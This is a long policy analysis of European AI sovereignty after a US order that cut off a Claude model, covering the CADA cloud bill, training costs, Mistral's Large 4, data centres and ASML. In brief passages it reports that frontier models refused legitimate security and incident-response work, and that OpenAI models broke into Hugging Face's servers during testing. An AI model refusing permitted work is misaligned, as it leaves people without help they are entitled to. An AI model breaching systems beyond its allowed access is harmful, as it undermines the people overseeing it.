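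If the hospital had signed its contract before 12 June 2026 and chosen Claude Fable 5 as its model, what happened next would have depended on where the model was running, and very little on the cloud service's sovereignty level.

If the cloud provider had passed the hospital's requests to servers that Anthropic controlled, the summaries would have stopped at all four levels. Patient records stored in the cloud would have remained available, because the American order didn't cover storage.

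The provider might instead have run a licensed copy in its own European data centre. An American company's subsidiary would have lost the model along with everyone else. A European-owned provider might have been physically able to keep its copy running, but doing so would probably have broken its licence, and perhaps American export rules, so few hospitals would want to rely on it.

A hospital using a downloaded open-weight model would have kept its summaries that weekend at any level, even level 1, because the American clouds kept working. A hospital using Fable 5 would have lost them even with a level 4 service.

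The levels would matter more if Washington ordered a cloud company, rather than a model developer, to stop serving Europeans. At level 1, the hospital could lose everything, including its records. At level 2, it would depend on the legal and technical barriers between the subsidiary and its American parent, which might not withstand a direct order. A level 3 provider could keep running its existing software, but might lose updates from American suppliers and have to carry out its migration plan. A level 4 provider should be able to continue operating, at least until its chips wore out.

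### What the bill leaves open about the model

Under Recital 10, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, renting access to an AI system over the internet counts as a cloud service, but "the AI system itself and its underlying model are excluded". The cloud levels therefore govern how a provider delivers a model and don't require the model to be European.

A developer that runs its own servers may count as a subcontractor, which the annexes define as a company that has a direct contract with the cloud provider and contributes to delivering the service. Anthropic would seem to fit that definition if it processed the hospital's requests on its own machines. It would then need an establishment, equipment and staff in the EU at level 2. As an American company, it could not take part at level 3, so the hospital would have been safe from the June cutoff only because it could never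 have bought the model.

A provider could reply that Anthropic only supplies the model, which the recital excludes. On that reading, a service could earn the top sovereignty grade even if a letter from an American official could make it stop working. Both readings are plausible, and the Parliament and the member states would do well to choose one before they pass the law.

The annexes also do not make clear whether an AI model counts as a software component that needs a backup. From level 2 upwards, auditors should ask for a tested plan to switch to other software if a supplier fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. Where no equivalent exists, the provider must at least have something that keeps basic functions going. If models count, the hospital's provider would need a second one ready, which is what European users of Fable 5 needed in June. Otherwise, it would need a replacement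 for its database but not for its AI.

Extending this rule to models would cost much less than building a European rival to Fable 5. The hospital would still get summaries, though they might be weaker for a few weeks.

Elsewhere in the bill, the Commission does try to promote European models. It could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time. The EU would then at least match the time they contributed, as far as its own share of Europe's public supercomputers allowed. The bill guarantees no minimum amount of computing time.

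### Points for European technology and the open-source rule

A model's origin also matters under a separate rule on "Union added value". When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give bidders credit for strengthening the European technology industry, for example by using software, chips or AI models from the EU. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the rule would apply whatever the contract's value.

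The criterion for European added value must be "ancillary and not decisive". A recital suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, but that figure would not bind buyers. Even 15 points could decide a close contest. For example, an American bid might earn 96 of the other 105 points and a European bid 90. If the American bid then got 3 points for European added value and the European bid got 12, the European bid would win by 102 to 99. The loser could argue in court that the criterion had been decisive.

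The bill also asks member states to aim to award at least a quarter of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. But the accompanying recital describes a narrower target, a quarter of the relevant innovation procedures, so the two passages need to be reconciled.

Under the "open source first" rule in Article 41, governments would have to encourage public bodies to use open-source software, taking into account security, cost and how well it works. Anyone can inspect, change and reuse the code of such software, which makes it easier to replace a supplier. The rule is weaker than its name suggests, because a ministry could still buy Microsoft Office if it had good reasons.

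The bill would require public bodies that voluntarily release their software to do so through a catalogue linked to a central EU one. This would help a town in Portugal find a program that a Finnish town had paid for, but it would not force the Finnish town to share it. Inside Global Tech overstates the requirement when it writes that public bodies would have to make software developed by or for them available for reuse.

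### The dispute over protectionism

The European Commission calls its framework transparent and non-discriminatory, and the levels apply the same tests to every foreign country. But in practice they mainly affect American companies, which hold most of the market and are subject to the laws that the tests describe. Whether this is protectionism depends on whether the restrictions match a real risk.

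The case for levels 3 and 4 is fairly strong. They would cover perhaps a tenth of public-sector cloud work, in areas such as defence and policing, where few governments would want a foreign state to be able to read the data or stop the service. The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's public procurement agreement that lets countries restrict access when necessary to protect public order or safety.

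That defence fits other parts of the bill less well. Level 1 applies to activities that member states have not identified as important to public order, though it is also the easiest level for a foreign company to meet. The added-value criterion is the most open to charges of protectionism, because it rewards bidders for using European technology even where a foreign product would pose no security risk. Hogan Lovells expects the bill's relationship with international trade law to be a critical issue in the negotiations.

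The business objection best supported by the bill itself is that it creates uncertainty. Inside Global Tech, Covington's blog, points out that providers will not know which levels they need until the member states have finished their assessments, and that public authorities may put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. Covington advises multinational technology companies, but the point would also apply to a small European provider, which would have to pay for an audit before it knew how many customers required one.

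The Commission accepts that the law would impose costs on public bodies and companies. It expects public bodies to recover their costs through cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing, and companies to benefit from one set of rules across the EU. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, approved the assessment for this law on 8 May but asked for further improvements. The forecast savings are plausible where a common standard replaces several national ones, but less plausible for a hospital that has to leave an American cloud within 12 months, since moving a complicated system that quickly is expensive.

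Europeans who want more independence have reason to find the bill too weak. Level 1 leaves most public data with companies subject to American courts, and the levels exclude chips and, on one reading, models. Private companies are free to ignore the levels, although the European Commission expects businesses in regulated industries to copy the public sector and could later require some of them to assess their own risks. The Commission admits in the financial statement that earlier data protection rules "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". CADA could have the same result if American companies set up subsidiaries that satisfied the auditors and public bodies kept buying from them.

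The Commission replies that protection should be proportionate and that most public services don't need the highest levels. This is sensible for a library catalogue but less convincing for the hospital, because a government that wanted to save money could assign patient records to level 2 and rely on untested barriers.

### The path to adoption

CADA needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. In December 2025 the Council asked for a law with common criteria for sovereign cloud services, so the principle has support, but the details will be harder to agree on. The same governments had already failed to agree on sovereignty conditions for the voluntary certificate, and Inside Global Tech predicts that the four levels will be one of the main points of dispute. Mondaq said in June that adoption before 2027 was unlikely and that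 the requirements for each level might still change.

Most of the rules would apply one year after the law entered into force. That is also the deadline for member states to finish their risk assessments and name the authorities that recognise cloud services. Recognition could then take four months or more, so the public register might be almost empty when public bodies first had to use it. In that case, many of them would need the exemption for when no recognised service is available. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, the hospital in Lyon might not have to leave an unsuitable provider until mid-2029.

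## The argument that AI independent of America and China is unrealistic

CADA would change who runs Europe's public cloud services, but it would not give Europe a model as strong as Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, a month after the summit, The Economist advised governments to stop trying to build one. *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* described the obstacles, and its companion editorial, *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*, called state-backed attempts to catch up with America's frontier models "doomed". Hindustan Times ran the editorial in India on 16 July as *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (2026).

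The Economist calls governments' motive for seeking independence "clear and compelling" and expects both America and China to restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the order against Anthropic as part of a "long line of events" in which the United States has used its technology as a weapon. The Biden administration proposed rationing advanced chips worldwide. Trump dropped that plan but has used America's lead in AI as leverage in trade talks.

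In July the Commerce Department was considering whether to vet every sale of American-designed AI chips worldwide and perhaps inspect the buyers. (The rule it issued in November was much narrower.) Chinese officials were also considering limiting foreigners' access to leading Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited by The Economist.

### Two claims behind one headline

The headline combines the claim that no country can own the whole AI stack, from chips to applications, with the claim that a government-backed laboratory cannot catch up with the frontier. Europe could do neither and still be hard to cut off, so these claims don't establish whether it can make its own decisions about AI.

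Hardly anyone disputes that owning the whole AI stack is unrealistic, and Brookings said so in February. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) reached the same conclusion about most nations based on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, but denied that they must therefore depend on the United States or China.

The Economist goes further, writing that most governments would find it prohibitively expensive to achieve "anything remotely resembling AI sovereignty". Whether that is true depends on how sovereignty is defined, since a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines with a few chips and no domestic chip industry. Allas (2026) argues in *AI and sovereignty* that the useful question is where in the stack, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth paying for.

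Allas, an economist, also thinks people underestimate how many substitutes exist, and cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding about goods that a country buys from only a few suppliers. In three-quarters of that trade, other countries supply the goods too. But the finding covers trade in general, and advanced AI chips look like an exception, since AMD, an alternative to Nvidia, is also American.

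The claim about catching up matters more for policy, because the European Commission wants to spend money on catching up. Its gigafactories and pooled computing time make the most sense if someone in Europe can use them to train a frontier model.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

The Economist is pessimistic mainly because of the money required. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion by July, and the magazine considers any effort that spends much less "not credible". Governments are far behind. CNAS estimates that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold over 2024 and 2025, and that governments had announced more than $70 billion for them.

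Together, those governments had promised less than either company had raised. The comparison is rough, because governments don't always spend what they announce, and some of the money is for data centres rather than models. Projects in many countries also share the money, so no single laboratory could spend $70 billion. But a count of state-backed projects leaves out purely private investment.

The size of a single training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, gives a more exact idea of the obstacle. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high.

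Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Mistral uses, can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose also that each chip costs $4 an hour to rent. Then:

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours;
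- 28 million chip-hours × $4 = about $110 million.

The same method gives a rough size for Mistral's newest model, Large 4. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of these chips, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the training time at roughly two months.

| | A run of 10²⁶ operations | Large 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 10²⁶ | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
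| Chip-hours | 28 million | 5.5 million |
| Cost at $4 per chip-hour | $110 million | $22 million |
| Time on 3,800 chips | 10 months | 2 months |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the chips reached only 20% of their top speed and cost $8 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $440 million. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work, which Blackwell chips do about twice as fast, the cost could fall towards $55 million.

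Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with a leading laboratory's budget. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It spent about $21 billion in three months, a rate of $84 billion a year. A $110 million training run would take a little over 0.1% of that. In ten months at the same rate, OpenAI would spend as much as the $70 billion that governments have announced.

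OpenAI spends much of its money answering users' questions, an expense that grows with revenue and that a European research project could mostly avoid. The rest pays for salaries, training data, failed runs and many smaller experiments, which a project trying to catch up would also need. The $110 million is the price of training a model once the developer knows how.

Kaplan makes the same distinction in his statement. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, which sounds encouraging for anyone with good researchers and few chips. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers need a lot of computing power to find better algorithms.

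A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 3,800 of Mistral's chips for ten months, and its scientists could test very little else on them. A European gigafactory with 75,000 chips of the same speed could finish the run in about 15 days. If one laboratory had the gigafactory to itself, it could spend the rest of the year on experiments.

The Economist's $100 billion threshold is therefore much too high for the cost of a capable model, though it may be about right for keeping up with companies that release a better one every few months.

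### How close Mistral has come

Mistral shows how far a European company can get with much less money. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, three years after its launch. Mistral called this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company, but OpenAI spends about as much in two weeks.

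Investors from several continents took part in the round. Samsung led it, and the others included Nvidia, funds managed by BlackRock and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mistral also sells cloud services, so auditors would examine these shareholdings if the company wanted one of CADA's higher grades.

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October and published its weights on the 29th. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. Mistral trained it on text in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU.

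Large 4 is strongest at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands, it scored 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, at 40%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). In blind comparisons of answers to programming tasks, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, Mistral reports, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

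The gap is wider on general ability. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to the *Mistral* page of Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which AI agents wrote from a report in the French trade publication ActuIA.

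That article also describes a change in the index that should worry supporters of open-weight models. The preview of Large 4 had scored 38 on the previous version. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that it was then the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies. On 27 October Artificial Analysis revised the index so that outsiders cannot see the questions or answers for 60% of the tests. Large 4 fell to 25. Twelve models with published or promised weights, including Large 4, lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5's score did not change.

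The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 12 points on the older tests to 26 on the new ones. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them, deliberately or not, to the older tests, which anyone could study. Or the new tests may happen to be harder in areas where those models are weak. Either way, a European company that chooses an open-weight model for independence is probably giving up more quality than the older scores suggested.

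Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But it scores 51% on Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind the Chinese models MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

Large 4 does have one practical advantage over the strongest American models. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws because they refuse the task. A weaker model that does the work is more useful to a security team that needs it done.

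Large 4 is improving quickly. Three weeks of extra training raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, expects larger models to follow. American developers are improving their models too, of course. "Big, Open and Mid-Pack", the verdict of Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, seems fair. ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.)

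On the evidence so far, The Economist is right that Europe has not caught up and will not soon. But Large 4 shows that a company can match the leading Chinese open-weight models at programming with a 10-megawatt cluster.

### Quaero and the record of governments

The Economist also argues that governments have a "feeble track record" in research that needs expensive scientists and risky bets. Its example is Quaero, a rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and that few people now remember.

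Quaero failed to challenge Google, but lack of money could explain that as well as bad management could. Germany left within two years to start its own programme. In 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for what remained, a multi-year research programme on searching text, images and sound. Google spent about $2.8 billion on research and development in that year alone, and better management could not have closed that gap.

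The example also leaves out the successes. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the founding capital of TSMC, which now makes the world's most advanced chips. The investment was risky, since American and Japanese companies were far ahead. The Economist itself lists Taiwanese chipmaking among the assets a country should prize.

Unlike Quaero, TSMC was one company with a single management, a clear product, and customers who could go elsewhere if its chips were bad. The French and German governments set up Quaero as a consortium and then disagreed about what it was for. A European frontier laboratory would run the same risk if every member state wanted a share of the jobs. CADA's "frontier AI priority projects", which need at least three member states, could face it too.

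Public investors have taken a different approach with Mistral. The French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped to create, all joined its latest funding round. They share the risk with private investors and leave the choice of researchers and projects to the company. This avoids most of what went wrong with Quaero, but it also means the governments cannot insist on a frontier model if Mistral finds something else more profitable.

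The record of governments is therefore a reason for Europe to be careful about how it spends public money on AI, but it is weaker evidence that such spending is pointless.

### American chips and Chinese models

The Economist's next premise is that most countries will rely on American chips, Chinese open-weight models or both, whatever they do. The part about Chinese models was nearly true when The Economist wrote this in July. Since October, European customers have had a European open-weight model that is about as good at programming as the Chinese ones. Two American developers, Meta and Reflection AI, also publish weights, but their models scored only 6% and 3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

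Large 4 does not end Europe's dependence on American chips. Mistral trained the model on Nvidia hardware, and even the compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral. The premise holds for hardware as long as Europe has no plant for advanced AI chips.

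A commentator in ThePrint, an Indian news site, argues that a national model is the cheapest layer of AI to develop and the least decisive, because the countries that control memory, chips and chipmaking machines can decide everyone else's fate. That is true over a period of years, because Mistral could not build a bigger cluster without new chips.

Europe's dependence on American models is a more immediate obstacle to sovereignty than its dependence on American chips, though The Economist treats the two as equal. A government can exploit dependence on models within hours, but dependence on chips only slowly. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 even though no one had interfered with Europe's chips.

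Dependence on Chinese open-weight models is also a slow risk. If Beijing restricted exports, the copies Europeans had already downloaded would keep working but gradually become obsolete. Stock adds that a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets. He sells an alternative to these models, and Nolan reports no example from him of this happening, so it is a possibility for customers to test for.

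In July, Hugging Face, the platform where developers publish open-weight models, used a Chinese model to respond after OpenAI models broke into its servers during testing. Its staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. They then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM. Mistral had not yet released Large 4, and a European team in the same position would probably have made the same choice.

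### Countries with choke points

Some allies control a step in the AI supply chain that others cannot quickly replace. The Economist names Taiwan for chipmaking, the Netherlands for ASML's lithography machines and South Korea for memory chips, but argues that "even the lucky few cannot build fully sovereign AI capabilities".

This is correct, but it applies to the United States too, since Nvidia and AMD depend on all three countries. If sovereignty meant building everything at home, the United States would not have it either. It is powerful in AI because others depend on it more than it depends on them, and because it has been willing to use that advantage, as it did when it cut off Fable 5.

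Europe's own choke point, ASML, probably does not give it comparable power. Chipmakers depend heavily on ASML's machines, but a ban on new ones would take years to affect the supply of AI because the machines already installed would keep working. ASML also buys essential parts from the United States, including light sources that its American subsidiary makes in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company. The decision to impose a ban would fall first to the Dutch government, which would have to risk the country's most valuable company for the sake of, say, a French bank's access to Mythos.

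A choke point of this kind may still deter an American government from the most extreme measures, such as a complete ban on chips for Europe. It is much less useful against a brief, easy measure like a letter to one model developer.

### The case from Mistral and Cohere

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, think democracies need more AI developers outside the United States. Mensch asked on The Economist's programme what would happen if America cut a country off from American models and data centres: "Are your factories going to still run?" Gomez told the G7 leaders at Évian that democracies should produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first.

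Both men profit when customers worry about losing access to a model. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" is the top request from Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who fear that someone could cut off a closed model. Cohere was looking for government customers at the lunch where Gomez spoke. Their interest is a reason to discount their claims about the quality of their own products, but it doesn't affect the argument about continuity, because the order of 12 June showed that the danger was real.

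Gomez's goal is harder to defend. A second-placed model from a democracy would give European buyers an alternative if the leading American developer had to shut them out. But if the second-placed developer were also American, the Commerce Department could require the same of it. A Canadian or European developer would have to overtake the best Chinese models to take second place. Large 4 has done so in some programming tests but not in general ability.

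Mensch's question is easier to answer. A factory with a tested open-weight model on its own chips would keep working, though perhaps less well. The Economist agrees with him here, since it recommends local data centres partly because they make it easier to switch to open-weight models.

The disagreement is about who should train those models. The Economist is content for other countries to use whatever weights developers publish, most of them Chinese. This has no drawback as long as the developers keep publishing. But they could stop because Beijing tells them to, or because a company decides its best model is worth more if kept closed. European users would then have a fallback that fell a little further behind the newest models every month.

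A European developer some way behind the frontier would be insurance against that, and it looks affordable. Training Large 4 cost perhaps $22 million in computing time, and Mistral has a science team of about 300 people, according to Franzen. Even with salaries, experiments and a larger cluster, the total would be a small fraction of the $100 billion that The Economist calls the minimum for catching up. Governments that take its advice to give up the race for the frontier would still have good reason to make sure at least one such developer survives in Europe and keeps publishing its weights.

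## What Europe can do without full independence

Besides keeping a European model developer in business, governments can prepare for another cut-off by building data centres, getting open-weight models ready as a fallback, using their hold on a scarce technology as leverage, bargaining as large customers, and pooling resources with other middle powers. Allas compares this spending to insurance and would weigh its cost against the likelihood of a cut-off and the damage it would do. Some of the spending, unlike ordinary insurance, is useful even if no cut-off comes, because the country gains skills and bargaining power.

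### Local data centres

If Washington withdraws a model, a data centre in Europe gives users somewhere to run a different one, though it cannot restore the original. An American company must obey an American order wherever its data centres are. To prepare for a cut-off, Europe therefore needs data centres run by operators the United States cannot easily command, with enough spare capacity to take on new users at short notice.

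The EU's main effort is its programme of AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened the call for tenders on 30 July. The call provides for up to seven sites (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Governments would commit to buying computing time as an "anchor customer" so that the builders can raise private money more easily. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the plan at about €30 billion. A third of that would be public, but only about €1 billion was committed at the launch. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

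Buying computing time is a sensible way to spend public money on sovereignty because it gives governments a claim on the machines. In a cut-off, they could switch their hours from research to hospitals and tax offices, if the contracts allow it.

The AI gigafactory programme is already late. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of its two lots to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit funds. The other lot closed on 3 December. Most of the public money is to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

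EuroHPC JU expects the sites to begin operating within 18 months of selection, which would be the second half of 2028 at the earliest. That would be unusually fast. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, estimates that a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, the quickest country. It takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The EU could still meet its target if the winning bidders already have sites with power.

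The Economist cites similar figures, three and a half years for Germany and two for the United States. The figures cover construction as well as the wait for a grid connection, and they include data centres that generate their own power, though The Economist describes them as the average wait for a connection. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the wait for the grid alone can reach nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, partly because "phantom" projects can clog the queue.

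Delays are expensive because a data centre with 100 megawatts of the latest Nvidia chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled an American site of that size, worth about $10 billion over its life:

| Change | Lost value |
| --- | --- |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |

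Citing this work, The Economist reports that a nine-month delay costs nearly as much as doubling the lifetime electricity bill. The midpoint between the figures for six months and a year is $448 million, which is consistent with that claim. Germany is 18 months slower than the United States, which would cost a German site almost 9% of its value if the American figures applied there.

Carnegie's researchers and The Economist both conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than hand out subsidies. This is good advice for attracting investors, but many of those waiting to invest are foreign, and faster permits do not determine who controls what gets built.

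The largest is SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. SoftBank Group (2026) announced in May that it would build 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France for up to €75 billion. The first phase would cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts in northern France by 2031. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so SoftBank's first phase would have room for about 15 gigafactories of the minimum size.

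Delivering the power is harder. SoftBank has not explained in its announcements how it will connect 3.1 gigawatts, let alone 5, according to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*. Chang (2026) reports in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* that officials and investors warned of delays from grid limits and approvals. But the French energy company EDF has since chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400-megawatt data centre at Bouchain, on the site of an old power station. In November the French authorities gave a 1.3-gigawatt SoftBank project fast-track status, according to a one-line report, Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026).

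*France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Macron's plans as resting on "other people's billions", including Canadian and possibly Gulf money. Foreign ownership is not always a problem in a US cut-off. SoftBank is further from Washington's reach than Amazon or Microsoft, so who rents its machines matters more than who owns them. If American companies rent most of them, Europe will host the data centres and supply their electricity but have little computing capacity it can use in an emergency. The Dutch cloud company Nebius may be more useful sooner. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that the company plans to open a site at Béthune in northern France by the end of 2026, at an eventual cost of €8 billion.

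All these projects need imported chips. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The letters may help Europe get the chips, but all three companies are American and subject to US export controls. Data centres therefore protect Europe fairly well against losing access to a model, but poorly against a long hardware embargo.

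### How a public agency would switch to an open-weight model

Suppose a German benefits agency with 10,000 staff uses a hosted American model to summarise applications and draft letters. On a Friday evening, the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners. The agency could be working again on Monday only if it had already taken several steps.

**The agency needs a copy of the weights.** It should download an open-weight model before a crisis, because the developer may have stopped offering the download by then. It should also check in advance that the licence allows this use.

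**It needs hardware.** Assume that each employee sends the model 30 requests a day and each answer is about 700 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Then:

- 10,000 staff × 30 requests × 700 tokens = 210 million tokens a day;
- over eight working hours, that is about 7,300 tokens a second, or 14,600 if the agency allows for busy periods;
- if one server with four chips produces 3,000 tokens a second, the agency needs five servers, or 20 chips;
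- at $4 per chip-hour, 20 chips cost about $700,000 a year.

The compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 runs on a server of this kind. The speed is an assumption, and long documents could easily double or triple the number of chips needed. The agency could save money by renting the chips only in an emergency, but every other organisation that had lost the model would be looking for chips at the same time.

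**The agency's software must be able to use another model.** *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) lists interoperability, the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together, as one of the three pillars of AI sovereignty. The agency's case-management program should therefore not depend on features only one developer offers. Engineers would probably still have to rewrite some instructions, because models respond differently to the same wording.

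**Staff must test the replacement model.** They could run both models on several hundred old cases and compare the mistakes. An error in a summary could make somebody lose their benefits, so the agency should know beforehand which tasks the weaker model does badly. It would then give those tasks back to people until access to the stronger model returned.

How much the agency loses depends on the task. Large 4 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its summary of a three-page letter may be almost as good. The agency would lose much more on work such as finding flaws in its own software.

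Allas's insurance comparison gives a rough test of whether the chips are worth $700,000 a year. If a long cut-off has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, the fallback has to prevent at least $14 million of damage when one happens. If the agency's staff would each lose an hour a day, worth $50, for 40 working days, the total loss would be $20 million, and the fallback would have to save 70% of the lost time to pay for itself. The case is much stronger if the agency uses the chips for routine work all year. It would then buy less from the American developer, and its staff would find problems with the open-weight model before they had to rely on it.

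This strategy weakens if open-weight models fall further behind. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium" and bases four scenarios on its size and the speed of AI progress. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, partly because the leading laboratories have learned to stop others from training on their models' answers. The agency's copy would work as well as before, but its staff would do poorer work than colleagues abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the opposite case, in which open models remain competitive and the frontier race matters less for many countries. The gap more than doubled on the new Artificial Analysis tests, which points towards "Chokepoint World".

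The agency also has to decide whether to use a Chinese model. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the agency would get no improved versions if Beijing adopted the limits on foreign access it was reportedly considering in July. A cautious agency would keep models from two countries and test the Chinese one for security problems on a machine with no internet connection.

By late 2026, European agencies had a reasonable European model to fall back on, but less reason than banks to practise switching to it. EU law already requires banks to have exit plans for critical technology suppliers. CADA, which would cover public bodies, leaves it unclear whether an AI model needs a backup.

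### What ASML gives Europe

Open-weight models reduce the damage from a cut-off, while control of a choke point might discourage the United States from ordering one. Europe's best-known choke point is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Winter-Levy argues that such leverage is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers.

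If Washington cut off access, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for these machines until Washington restored it. Stopping maintenance would work faster than withholding new machines, because chip factories need ASML's spare parts and engineers to keep their existing machines running.

The factories that matter most to American AI are outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips mainly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. To put real pressure on Nvidia, Europe would have to harm Taiwan and South Korea, two friendly economies that had nothing to do with the order. A ban on sales to the United States alone would mostly hurt companies such as Intel and Micron, while Nvidia could keep buying from Asia.

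American officials have also had considerable influence over who may buy from ASML. The Netherlands issues the company's export licences, but in the most important cases it has acted in line with American policy. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew a licence that ASML needed to ship its most advanced type of machine to China. In 2023, again under American pressure, it began requiring licences for some older types too.

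The EU could restrict exports under its anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023. The law applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or a member state, and member states must first agree by a qualified majority that this has happened. The June order came with no demand on Europe, so the law probably would not have applied.

If Europe carried out the threat, the United States could respond within hours by restricting models and cloud services, and more slowly by restricting chips and the American parts that ASML needs. These measures would affect European users long before an American AI company ran short of chips. ASML's customers would also have a new reason to fund a rival. A rival would be very hard to build, but it would permanently end Europe's advantage.

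Europe's leverage through ASML can therefore help deter a long embargo, but it is not suited to resolving a two-week dispute over one company's safeguards. European governments do not appear to have threatened to use it in June, which was sensible.

Europe could develop other choke points. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the policy researcher suggests modern factories that integrate closely with frontier models. Leicht warns against selling robotics factories to foreign buyers for a few billion now, since those factories might give a country its stake in a much larger AI economy. European manufacturing has the advantage of involving many countries, whereas the decision about ASML falls mainly to one. But the factories have to be hard to replace. Otherwise, Leicht expects the United States to build the same capacity at home.

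### Bargaining as a customer and a host

The Economist recommends becoming a big customer of America's AI laboratories. The laboratories need revenue to justify their investments, so they would have a reason to lobby against restrictions that hurt foreign buyers. The magazine also imagines agreements in which a developer promises a country the same models Americans get, in return for data centres.

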